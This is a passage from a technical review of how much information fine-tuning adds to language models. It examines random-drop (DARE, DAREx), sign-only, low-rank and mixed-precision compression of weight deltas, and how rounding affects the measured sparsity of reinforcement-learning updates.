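Keeping only the largest 2% of the changes recovered 95% of the gain without rescaling. The useful part of the update was concentrated in a small number of large entries, which is nearly the opposite of what DARE relies on. This result comes from one model on one task, but RL also tends to leave many stored weights unchanged, so the gain may be spread over fewer entries.

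### Two controls

Yu and colleagues argue that SFT only unlocks abilities, partly on the evidence that models lose most of their performance when DARE deletes just 10% of their complete fine-tuned weights. WizardMath-13B fell from 64.22 to 0.38 on GSM8K, WizardLM-13B from 67.20 to 8.56 on AlpacaEval, and WizardCoder-Python-13B from 63.41 to 0.0 on HumanEval.

These scores support the earlier objection that damaging the base also breaks any new skill built on it. WizardMath-13B scored far below its own base model, which scores 17.80 on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' tests, so the deletion destroyed abilities the model had before fine-tuning.

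The comparison is also unequal because the full weights are much larger than the changes. Applying DARE at p = 0.1 to a weight of 0.02 gives an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0067. Deng and colleagues report an average change of 0.0004 in WizardMath-7B, and applying DARE at p = 0.9 to a change of that size gives an error of about 0.0012. Dropping 10% of the full weights therefore disturbs a weight more than five times as much as dropping 90% of the changes, so one would expect it to do more damage whether or not the changes held new knowledge. A fairer control would disturb the base weights and the changes by the same amount.

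A different experiment comes closer to testing the argument. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Yu and colleagues normally measured WizardCoder's delta from Code Llama, but here they measured it from Llama 2, so it also included the changes from the code training. Deleting 10% of this larger delta lowered the HumanEval score from 63.41 to 0.0.

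Training on 500 billion tokens almost certainly taught the model something, so the result fits the idea that DARE fails when training adds a lot. But the weight changes were also very large. Measured from Llama 2, 60% of them are larger than 0.015, while the corresponding threshold measured from Code Llama is 0.00007. Changes of 0.015 are about as large as ordinary weights, so deleting a tenth of them does much the same damage as deleting a tenth of the model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether DARE failed because of what the changes contained or because of their size.

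Yu and colleagues think that whether DARE works depends on the size of the weight changes. Their rule of thumb is that it works when most changes are within about 0.002 of zero. The rule doesn't cover the extremes. In WizardLM-13B, 80% of the changes are within 0.0016, but the largest is 0.048.

Deng and colleagues also tested a model well outside this range. MetaMath-llema-7B had extra training on a large collection of mathematical text, and its weights differ from Llama 2's by 0.017 on average. DARE lowered its GSM8K score from 64.50 to 51.00 at a drop rate of 10%, and to zero at 30%. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest changes first, still scored 61.00 after removing 30% of the changes and 47.50 after removing half. DARE can therefore fail even when many of the changes matter little, so its failure is weak evidence that a delta is full of information.

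### DAREx

Deng and colleagues designed DAREx to make random deletion work where DARE fails. They attribute those failures to the two parts of the noise formula, the factor p/(1−p) and the size of the terms $\Delta_{ij} x_j$, and address each with a separate change.

Their first change is to the multiplier. DAREx-q multiplies the survivors by 1/q, where q is larger than 1−p, and so accepts a weaker update in return for less noise. To see why this helps, let S be the size of the signal and N the standard deviation of DARE's noise. If a smaller multiplier reduces the update to a fraction s of its full strength, it reduces the noise by the same fraction. The expected squared error is then

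$$(1-s)^2 S^2 + s^2 N^2, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \quad s = \frac{S^2}{S^2 + N^2}$$

In the example with 4,096 inputs that all push the same way, the best s at p = 0.99 is 0.98, so DARE's usual multiplier is nearly ideal. If the signs are random, the best s is 0.01, which means not rescaling.

Real models seem to fall in between. For BERT at p = 0.99, Deng and colleagues found that the best q was about 0.018 on CoLA, a test of judging grammaticality, and 0.033 on SST-2, a test of classifying reviews as positive or negative. DARE would use 0.01. The best values correspond to strengths of 0.56 and 0.30 and, by the formula above, to noise roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the size of the signal. This reading is rough because they chose q from the output of the whole network, not of a single layer, but it suggests that the redundancy in these deltas is real but limited.

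One can choose q by testing several values on labelled examples or, without labels, by picking the value that keeps the model's final outputs closest to the original's on a single batch of text. On BERT, choosing q with labelled examples raised the CoLA score from 4.25 to 48.96, compared with 56.24 before any deletion. On SST-2 it raised accuracy from 51.00%, about the level of guessing, to 85.64%. The table gives GSM8K scores for four mathematics models, again with q chosen using labelled examples.

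| Model | Full delta | DARE, 95% dropped | DAREx-q, 95% dropped | DARE, 99% dropped | DAREx-q, 99% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel-7B | 58.32 | 37.30 | 47.20 | 0.00 | 20.20 |
| MetaMath-7B | 65.50 | 58.22 | 59.05 | 0.00 | 34.87 |
| WizardMath-7B | 54.90 | 47.10 | 49.81 | 0.00 | 35.63 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2-0.5B | 42.00 | 0.00 | 30.70 | 0.00 | 19.17 |

These are large improvements over DARE, but with 99% of the weight changes dropped, the models still lose much of what they gained from fine-tuning. Llama 2-7B, the base model for the first three, scored 13.57 in Liu and colleagues' tests of BitDelta. If that score is comparable, Abel-7B kept only about 15% of its gain and WizardMath-7B about half.

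The other change is to the fine-tuning itself. Deng and colleagues added a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, so that training produces smaller changes. On SST-2, ordinary fine-tuning gave RoBERTa an accuracy of 92.09%, and deleting 99% of the delta with DARE reduced it to 51.81%. With the penalty, the model reached 92.89%, and after the same deletion it still scored 91.95%.

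The two versions of RoBERTa started from the same base model, trained for the same task and reached nearly the same accuracy, but one depended on most of its delta while the penalised version could lose 99% of it. The penalised version shows that the task never required most of the delta's entries, which supports the view that fine-tuning needs to add little here. But how much of a delta one can delete also depends heavily on how the developers trained the model, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the model learned.

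## Keeping only a few directions of the weight change

Unlike BitDelta and DARE, which treat every entry of a weight delta separately, low-rank truncation works on each matrix as a whole, keeping only the largest pieces of its singular value decomposition. It often does poorly on models fine-tuned on example answers. But after reinforcement learning, a single piece per matrix can reproduce nearly all of a model's improvement in mathematics. This is better evidence than BitDelta or DARE provides that post-training can add little.

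### How truncation works

In symbols, the decomposition of a delta into rank-1 pieces is

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r$$

Each $u_i$ and $v_i$ is a unit vector, which represents a direction. If $x$ is the input to the layer, piece $i$ takes the component of $x$ along the input direction $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and adds that amount of the output direction $u_i$ to the layer's output.

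Rank-k truncation keeps the first k pieces. No other matrix of rank k comes closer to Δ in squared error, and the share of the squared size that it keeps is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_r^2}$$

One piece of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, which take 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. Storing one bit per matrix entry takes 128 times as many bits, so rank 128 takes as much space as BitDelta's signs.

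Keeping only the signs of a Gaussian delta preserves 64% of its squared size. Truncation with the same amount of storage keeps the first 128 of the 4,096 directions, and it stays closer to the original only if those directions hold more than 64%. In a matrix of independent random numbers they would hold about 11%, so truncation can match the signs only if fine-tuning concentrated its changes in a few directions.

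### A chat model at rank 128

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 2-7B Chat. The table shows their scores, with the recovered gain in brackets. Rank 128 averages slightly less than one bit per weight because some of the model's matrices are not square.

| Version of the delta | Bits per weight | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 38.96 | 13.57 | – |
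| Full | 16 | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| Signs | 1 | 41.10 (34%) | 18.27 (51%) | 6.31 |
| Signs, after distillation | 1 | 44.95 (94%) | 20.24 (73%) | 6.47 |
| Rank 128 | 0.8 | 43.90 (78%) | 17.82 (46%) | 5.68 |
| Rank 128, after distillation | 0.8 | 43.32 (69%) | 11.83 (−19%) | 5.85 |
| Rank 16 | 0.1 | 42.57 (57%) | 7.13 (−70%) | 4.73 |
| Rank 16, after distillation | 0.1 | 42.42 (54%) | 5.05 (−93%) | 4.99 |

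After distillation, BitDelta's signs clearly do better than the rank-128 approximation. Before distillation, the two are much closer. Rank 128 does better on TruthfulQA, about as well on GSM8K and worse in conversation. Much of BitDelta's advantage therefore comes from distillation, which improved the sign-based model but lowered the rank-128 model's mathematics score to below that of the base model.

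A rank-16 approximation of the weight change kept more than half the gain on TruthfulQA but made the model much worse at mathematics than it was before fine-tuning. Avoiding common misconceptions may take a simpler weight change than solving mathematics problems, although this result comes from only one model.

For one matrix in Vicuna-7B, Liu and colleagues also plotted how the delta's squared size accumulates over its directions. They concluded that deltas from full fine-tuning are "fairly high rank", which makes them hard to approximate with only a few directions.

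### Giving the large pieces more bits

One can also keep many directions and store most of them at low precision. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, one bit per entry is enough to store 128 directions at 16 bits per number, or 800 directions if 32 of them use 8 bits per number, 256 use 3 bits and 512 use 2 bits.

Delta-CoMe, which Ping and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way, giving more bits to the directions with larger singular values. Its designers chose the bit widths by experiment. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization*, derived a rule for choosing them and called the resulting method PrinMix. If rounding changes the input direction $v_i$ by a small error $\delta_i$, and X is a sample of the layer's inputs, the error in the layer's output is

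$$e_i = \sigma_i^2 \cdot \delta_i X X^{\top} \delta_i^{\top}$$

When every direction gets the same number of bits, the second factor is similar for all of them, while $\sigma_i^2$ falls steeply from the first direction to the last. The same rounding error does a hundred times as much damage in a piece that is ten times as large. Each extra bit cuts the squared rounding error to roughly a quarter, so the larger piece should get three or four more bits.

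PrinMix estimates this error for every direction at several bit widths, including zero, which means dropping the direction. An optimization program then finds the combination of bit widths that fits the budget with the smallest total error. Before rounding the output directions, PrinMix also adjusts them to compensate for the errors from rounding the input directions.

Xiong and colleagues compressed the deltas of eight models to a sixteenth of their original size. The table gives the recovered gain for some of these models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems. The two DeepSeek models learned from reasoning written by a stronger model.

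| Fine-tuned model | Test | Base → fine-tuned | Truncation | BitDelta | Delta-CoMe | PrinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 84.8 → 94.8 | −145% | −8% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 70.6 → 80.2 | −115% | 6% | 44% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | HumanEval | 72.0 → 87.2 | 80% | 76% | 86% | 89% |
| MetaMath-13B | GSM8K | 4.3 → 71.0 | 90% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
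| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 70.6 → 86.0 | 10% | −449% | 77% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 76.4 → 87.4 | −175% | 58% | 1% | 35% |

Mixed precision usually keeps far more of the gain than plain truncation, so the smaller directions must contribute to the gain. The 14-billion-weight DeepSeek model is an exception: BitDelta did best on it, and Delta-CoMe kept almost none of the gain. Relative percentages can also make the differences between the two mixed-precision methods look larger than they are. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, PrinMix scored 36.7% and Delta-CoMe 30.0%, a difference of about two problems, which Xiong and colleagues report as a 22.3% relative improvement.

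### One direction after reinforcement learning

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) cut far more from the weight changes of models that had learned mathematics through RL with an automatic checker. They kept only the largest piece of each matrix's change, scaled it up until its norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) matched that of the full change, and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting model reached 99.17% of the fully trained model's score.

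Keeping one direction per matrix in a model with the shape of Llama 2-7B takes about 2.5 million numbers, or 40 million bits, compared with 6.5 billion bits for BitDelta's signs. The largest fine-tuning dataset that Vergara-Browne and colleagues considered is 30 million bits, so this compression gives nearly as tight a limit on the added information as the size of the training data does.

Enlarging the piece is essential. In one RL-trained model, the top piece had 19% of the full update's norm, so scaling it up to the full norm moves the weights about five times as far in that direction as training did. When Cai and colleagues varied the piece's size, scores peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, which is still more than three times the original size.

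We would again have expected the enlarged piece to fail, judging by its distance from the full update in weight space. Its cosine similarity with the full update is only 0.19, compared with about 0.80 for BitDelta's signs on a Gaussian delta. The enlarged piece's squared error is 1.6 times the squared size of the update, so deleting the update would have given a smaller error.

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with other kinds of training. Their "relative accuracy" is the truncated model's score divided by the fully trained model's score, here on MATH-500:

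| Training | Norm of update | Top direction | Top 10% of directions | Top 50% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (an algorithm called DAPO) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference tuning on fixed pairs (DPO) | 0.79 | 62% | 75% | 88% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56% | 72% | 80% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 4% | 12% |
| Distillation on a stronger model's answers | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3% | 3.5% |

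They attribute the pattern partly to the source of the training text. A model that learns from its own answers only has to reinforce what it already does, while imitating answers from another source requires wider changes. The two kinds of distillation fit this explanation well.

The table also fits a simpler explanation based on update size. Across all five rows, the smaller the update, the better a single direction did. Matching the norm makes the top piece of the SFT update 13 times larger, and that update was already about a thousand times the size of the RL update. Overshooting by a factor of five may be harmless when the steps are tiny but ruinous when they are large. Separating the two explanations would require RL and SFT updates of similar size.

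### Share of the score or share of the gain

Cai and colleagues describe the result in their abstract as recovering over 99% of "performance gains", but relative accuracy is a share of the final score, not of the gain.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives scores that show how much relative accuracy and recovered gain can differ. RL training raised the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, which Cai and colleagues also used, from 73.9 to 88.5 on a mathematics test. The untrained model would already have a relative accuracy of 84%. A relative accuracy of 99% would mean a recovered gain of 94%, and one of 96% would mean a recovered gain of only 76%.

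The main result still holds after this correction. In a further experiment, for which they report the actual scores, Cai and colleagues used RL to train a small Qwen3 model to play a simple form of poker. At the end of training, the full model won 65% of its games and the one-direction version won 62%. The full model had won 3% early in training, so the single direction kept roughly 95% of the gain. Both versions scored 77% on MATH-500, up from 45% near the start.

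The figures for SFT and distillation are harder to believe. If they are shares of the final score, the truncated models did far worse than their base models. Xiong and colleagues truncated the delta of the same distilled DeepSeek model to a budget that allows about 3% of the directions in a square matrix. The result scored 72.2 on MATH-500, which is 84% of the final score and 10% of the gain. Cai and colleagues list 2.5% for the top 1% of directions and 3% for the top 10%. Enlarging the truncated delta may have ruined the model, or these figures may be shares of the gain.

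They also report a relative accuracy of only 47% for SFT after keeping 90% of the directions. Even in a matrix of random numbers, the smallest tenth of the directions holds less than 0.1% of the squared size, so dropping them should hardly matter. RL updates probably lose less accuracy than SFT updates when truncated, since plain truncation also failed on several of the SFT models above, but the difference is unlikely to be as large as 100% against 2.5%.

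### Full rank and one useful direction

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that RL updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank for matrices of their size. This seems to contradict a finding that one direction is enough.

The two findings concern different properties of the weight change. Rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. Adding a tiny random number to each entry of a rank-1 matrix raises its rank to the maximum, and rounding the stored weights can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues asked which directions a model needs to pass a mathematics test, and the rank of the matrix is almost irrelevant to that.

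The remaining directions, however, together hold most of the update's squared size. A piece with 19% of the norm has only about 4% of the squared size, which leaves 96% for the others. In a matrix with 4,096 directions, the top piece would be about 13 times as large as a typical one of the others. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found one large singular value followed by a long tail in almost every layer of the RL-trained models they examined.

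Ye and colleagues argue that the tail comes from training, not random noise, because it declines smoothly, almost in a straight line. But the singular values of a random matrix decline in much the same way, and a single strong direction on top of noise would produce a similar plot, so the shape can't show whether the tail comes from training or noise.

One plausible explanation for how 4% of an update can produce nearly all of its effect is that the top direction acts consistently. If the inputs to a layer usually have a component along $v_1$, the top piece pushes the output the same way each time. The effects of the thousands of small pieces depend more on the particular input, and they may largely cancel out over a long answer. Enlarging the top piece would then make up for whatever the small pieces had added to its effect.

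Cai and colleagues also tested other large pieces of the weight change one at a time and found that several raised scores substantially, though less than the top direction did. Training seems to have put much the same improvement into several directions, any of which can supply part of it.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of an answer by the one-direction model, about one sentence, and let the base model write the rest. The base model then performed nearly as well as the fully trained one. They also looked at where the trained model departs from the base model's most likely token, and typically found openings such as "Alright" and turning points such as "Wait". The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had started in the right way. This evidence directly supports the view that this kind of training brings out existing abilities, and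 it doesn't depend on how anyone measures the size of a delta.

### A task that needs more directions

Xu and colleagues trained a model with RL to do household tasks in a text game, then truncated the weight update. They do not describe enlarging the pieces they kept.

| Version of the update | Success rate | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 0% |
| Rank 1 | 34.5% | 28% |
| Rank 25 | 71.2% | 88% |
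| Rank 50 | 77.1% | 98% |
| Full | 78.3% | 100% |
| Signs only | 79.8% | 102% |

One direction was far from enough here. The task may need more because the model has to explore rooms, find objects and remember what it has done. But the rank-1 version also wasn't enlarged, as Cai and colleagues' was, so it had only a fraction of the update's strength and might have failed for that reason alone. Nobody can tell from these numbers which reason matters more. Fifty directions is still few, about 1.4% of those in the model's smaller square matrices, where storing them takes less than half a bit per weight.

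In a variant, Xu and colleagues first used RL to train the model to predict how the game would respond to an action, then trained it to complete tasks. The final model succeeded 84.4% of the time. Cutting the update from the prediction stage to rank 1 lowered this to 78.7%, while cutting the update from the task stage to rank 1 lowered it to 45.0%. They conclude that what the model learned about predicting the game lies in very few directions. However, they did not test removing the prediction update entirely, so the one remaining direction may have contributed little.

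### One direction through the whole of training

Wei and colleagues also describe RL updates as rank-1, but in a different sense. They saved a model after every training step, wrote each matrix's change so far as one long row of numbers, stacked the rows, and applied singular value decomposition to the stack. Each direction in this decomposition is a pattern of changes covering the entire matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the pattern takes 16.8 million numbers to describe and can have full rank. The result therefore shows that the path of training is nearly straight, but it doesn't show that the final update is small.

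If the weights move in a straight line during training, one can predict the final weights from the early steps. Wei and colleagues found the main direction of the weight change from the first 75 of 500 steps, fitted a line to the distance travelled along that direction, and extended the line. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the predicted model scored 85.6 on the mathematics test, compared with 85.5 for the fully trained model and 64.0 before training. For Qwen3-8B-Base, they recovered 92% of the gain using a fifth of the training. So after the early steps, RL mostly moved these models further in the same direction.

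The prediction failed when Wei and colleagues used only 50 steps and extended the line to step 1,000. Qwen3-8B-Base then scored 22.7, far below its score before any training.

Researchers disagree about whether the path is straight. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, fitted lines to the top piece of each update over ten saved models and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameters, the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Wei and colleagues hold one direction fixed and track only the distance along it, while the top piece of the update can change direction during training. The linear fits that Cai and colleagues report are weaker evidence than they look, because each one uses thousands of numbers per saved model to match a single accuracy score, and with that much freedom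 even random numbers would fit well.

### Input and output directions

Ye and colleagues suggest that only the output direction of the top piece is easy to learn. They used RL to train a rank-1 adapter, which has one input direction and one output direction per matrix, and compared it with the top piece of a full update. Overall, the two had a cosine similarity near zero, but their output directions were consistently closer to each other than their input directions were.

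Their explanation comes from the gradient. Write the adapter as $ab^{\top}$, let x be the layer's input, and let g be the error signal that training sends back to its output. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \propto g\,(x^{\top} b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} \propto x\,(g^{\top} a)$$

Training pushes the output direction a along the error signal g and the input direction b along the input x. If the error signals point in similar directions, a settles quickly. The inputs vary with the context, so b has no single direction to settle on. Ye and colleagues conclude that low-rank matrices capture the input side of an RL update poorly.

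Xu and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry. They compared two RL updates for the same game, one from a model trained directly on the tasks and one from the task stage of the model that had first learned to predict the game. The top input directions overlapped by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the top output directions overlapped by only 0.04. For a second model, on a customer-service task, the overlaps were 0.81 and 0.04. Adapters and full updates may behave differently, but so far only one kind of comparison supports the claim that the input side is hard to describe with a low-rank approximation.

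### What the other directions do

A truncated model can keep its mathematics score and still differ from the original in other ways. Ye and colleagues cut the update back to its top direction every ten steps during training on number puzzles and school mathematics. The reward on the training questions was clearly lower than with ordinary RL, but accuracy on new questions was nearly as high. Part of what the other directions held seems to have helped only with the training questions.

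They also reduced the weight changes of five finished models to one enlarged direction and tested the models outside mathematics, on instruction-following, general knowledge and SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. Scores fell in 16 of 20 comparisons. For a 32-billion-weight model trained with DAPO, the score fell from 53.4 to 46.7 on instruction-following, from 86.5 to 83.4 on general knowledge and from 86.6 to 82.2 on SafetyBench.

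The largest change, though, was an improvement. A Llama model trained with both SFT and RL scored 45.2 on SafetyBench, and its truncated version scored 66.1. Truncation apparently undid some of the damage from training.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller directions preserve a model's other abilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because a base model has most of its knowledge without any of these directions. The enlarged top piece may be causing the harm by pushing the model several times further in one direction than training did. The full update may avoid this because it doesn't go as far. Repeating the same tests with the top piece at its original size would show which explanation is right.

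## How many weights reinforcement learning changes at all

Another method is to compare a model's stored weights before and after training and count how many stayed the same, which is simpler than cutting down a finished delta and testing what is left. Researchers call the unchanged share the update sparsity. RL usually leaves far more weights unchanged than SFT does, but much of this difference arises because RL takes small training steps, and rounding to bf16 can erase such small changes. The difference is therefore weaker evidence that RL adds little than it first appears.

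### Comparing released models

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after each stage of post-training. Their use of "RL" includes preference tuning on fixed pairs of answers. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001.

By this test, RL and preference tuning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged in ten models. The figure was 86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with RL directly from a base model, and 95.2% for the preference-tuned version of Tülu 3 70B. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models tested. The changes were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices.

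Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the unchanged weights had mattered to training. They trained a model in the usual way, noted which weights had changed, and repeated the training from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. A preference-tuned model averaged 41.9 on several reasoning tests after the restricted training and 40.3 after the full training. An RL-trained model scored 72.2 on MATH-500 after the restricted training and 69.8 after the full training. The two versions of each model matched on most of their weights, 94.0% for the preference-tuned model and 90.5% for the RL-trained one.

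The agreement between the weights is less impressive than it sounds, because the frozen weights match automatically. If these runs left the same share of weights unchanged as the corresponding released models (81.4% and 77.0%), only about 60% to 70% of the weights that changed ended up at matching values. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but this was a loose test, because at the learning rate used, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

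The test scores are better evidence, because freezing most of the model didn't lower them, so those weights didn't have to change. But the remaining weights could adjust during training to make up for the frozen ones, so the experiment doesn't show that deleting the small changes from a finished model would be harmless.

### Counting the smaller changes

A fixed cutoff of 0.00001 misses many changes to small weights. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged, even though bf16 stores the two values differently. *The Path Not Taken* counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value stays the same. By this test, on a newer set of models, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT, the shares quoted earlier.

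Some models have figures from both kinds of test. For the first four in the table, both come from Mukherjee and colleagues, who repeated their count with a cutoff a thousand times smaller. For the last two, *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures with the larger cutoff, and *The Path Not Taken* gives the exact ones.

| Model | Training | Unchanged, cutoff of 0.00001 | Unchanged, tiny cutoff or exact match |
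|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B | Preference tuning | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | Preference tuning | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | RL | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | RL | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RL | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | RL | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The stricter test lowers most of the figures considerably, but they stay well above those for SFT in *The Path Not Taken*.

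The shares of weights that SFT and RL leave unchanged overlap, however. Using the larger cutoff, Wu and colleagues found one SFT model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with 47%. In two models they tracked during RL, the unchanged share fell as training went on. Mukherjee and colleagues saw it level off at around 80% in one run. The lowest RL figures in *The Path Not Taken*, 36% and 38%, are for two versions of a small model that had unusually long RL training.

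### How rounding hides small steps

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied the same effect one training step at a time. In large RL systems, some computers train the model while others use it to write answers, so the first group has to keep sending new weights to the second. Sending only the weights that changed would save a lot of network traffic.

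They trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on mathematics problems. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, which gives the direction to move a weight. Yet about 99% of the bf16 weights were unchanged after the step, because nearly all the updates were too small to alter the stored values.

The size of a move depends mostly on the learning rate. The usual training algorithm, Adam, changes each weight by

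$$|\Delta w| \approx \eta \cdot \frac{|m|}{\sqrt{v}}$$

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is 1 and the weight moves by η, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps switching sign, m is close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate η of 3 × 10⁻⁶. A change to a weight w shows up in bf16 only if it is at least roughly |w|/256, so a single step shows up only in weights with magnitudes below about 256η, or 0.0008. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the models they examined had larger magnitudes than that.

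For a weight of 0.02, reaching the threshold takes

$$\frac{0.02/256}{3 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 26 \text{ steps}$$

in the same direction. These steps add up in the more precise copy of the weights.

If the steps go up and down at random, the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the same weight would need around 26², or nearly 700, steps to move as far. This helps explain why so many weights still look unchanged after hundreds of steps, even though they may have moved at every one.

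Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, showed how much the count depends on the number format. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights and counted how many weights changed per update in four formats:

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

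The training was the same in every row, so the format alone can make an update seem to change nearly all of the weights or almost none. Hu and colleagues also found that at least 98% of bf16 weights stayed the same in each update, in models with up to 671 billion weights.

These counts are for single updates, but rounding also matters over whole training runs. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their RL training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The sparsity disappeared, so it had come from rounding away small changes. Keeping those changes made no difference to performance, which agrees with the experiment in which Mukherjee and colleagues froze most of the model.

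### Learning rate and training data

Rounding also applies to SFT, so it can't by itself explain why RL leaves more weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is the training data. In RL, a model learns from text it was already likely to write, so it needs to change little.

They support this with one case from SFT and one from RL. SFT on answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had written itself left 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference tuning on unfamiliar answers left only 8% of Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged. Two common ways of limiting RL updates, a penalty for drifting from the original model and a cap on the gradient, had almost no effect on how many weights changed. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also reports that few weights change when a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers.

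But developers also tend to use lower learning rates for RL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, looked up the learning rates of the models that Mukherjee and colleagues had compared. The median was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT, ten times the median of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for RL and preference tuning.

They then separated the two explanations in an experiment. They trained models with 1 billion weights to imitate models with 8 billion, using either the small model's own answers or the large model's. They varied the learning rate independently of whose answers they used, and counted the weights that moved by less than 0.000001. These made up 85% to 90% of the weights at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 52% to 60% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At a given learning rate, training on the small model's own answers never left more weights unchanged than training on the large model's.

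*The Path Not Taken* reports something similar for RL itself, where raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

The learning rate is probably only part of the explanation. SFT changed most of the weights in the 70-billion-weight Tülu model at a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, while preference tuning at a rate four times higher left 77% of a Mistral model's weights unchanged. The number of steps may explain some of this difference, since many small steps in a consistent direction can add up to a large change in a weight.

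RL as developers usually run it moves weights less than SFT does, partly because high learning rates can make RL unstable. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, this happened at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so developers can rarely choose a rate high enough to make RL updates look like those of SFT.

However, the share of unchanged weights doesn't show how much a model learned. With one of the two training objectives that Piskorz and colleagues tested, the small models reached 71% to 73% accuracy on the new tasks at both learning rates, even though about half of the weights were unchanged at one rate and nearly nine tenths at the other.

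The number of weights an update changes is also a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that RL may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than SFT because it changes fewer weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that RL forgets less, but sparsity can't be the reason, since the updates were no longer sparse in 32-bit training and performance was unaffected.

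They looked for a better predictor of forgetting using a small image classifier that they could retrain many times. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the change in the classifier's output probabilities on the new task explained 96%. This measure also predicted forgetting in language models, though less accurately. So even for forgetting, measuring the change in behaviour directly is better than inferring it from the weights.

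### Where the changes land

Different RL runs tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with different random seeds, and 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. *The Path Not Taken* compares five RL models that developers had trained from the same starting model using different data and methods. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along the rows or columns of the weight matrices.

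*The Path Not Taken* offers a three-part explanation:

1. Each RL step keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. The structure of the pre-trained weights steers the changes away from the directions that matter most in each matrix.
3. Rounding hides the smallest changes, so the update looks sparse.

According to the paper, rounding alone can't produce the pattern because the training system keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so RL must also tend to change certain parts of the model more than others.

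Rounding is a simpler explanation for some of its evidence for this preference. RL changed fewer of the "principal" weights than expected by chance, and more of the small ones. The principal weights are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each matrix, so they tend to be large weights, and a large weight has to move further before its bf16 value changes. In one model that Miahi and Belilovsky measured, a weight near the small end of the range needs only one or two steps at their learning rate to change, while one near the large end needs almost 50.

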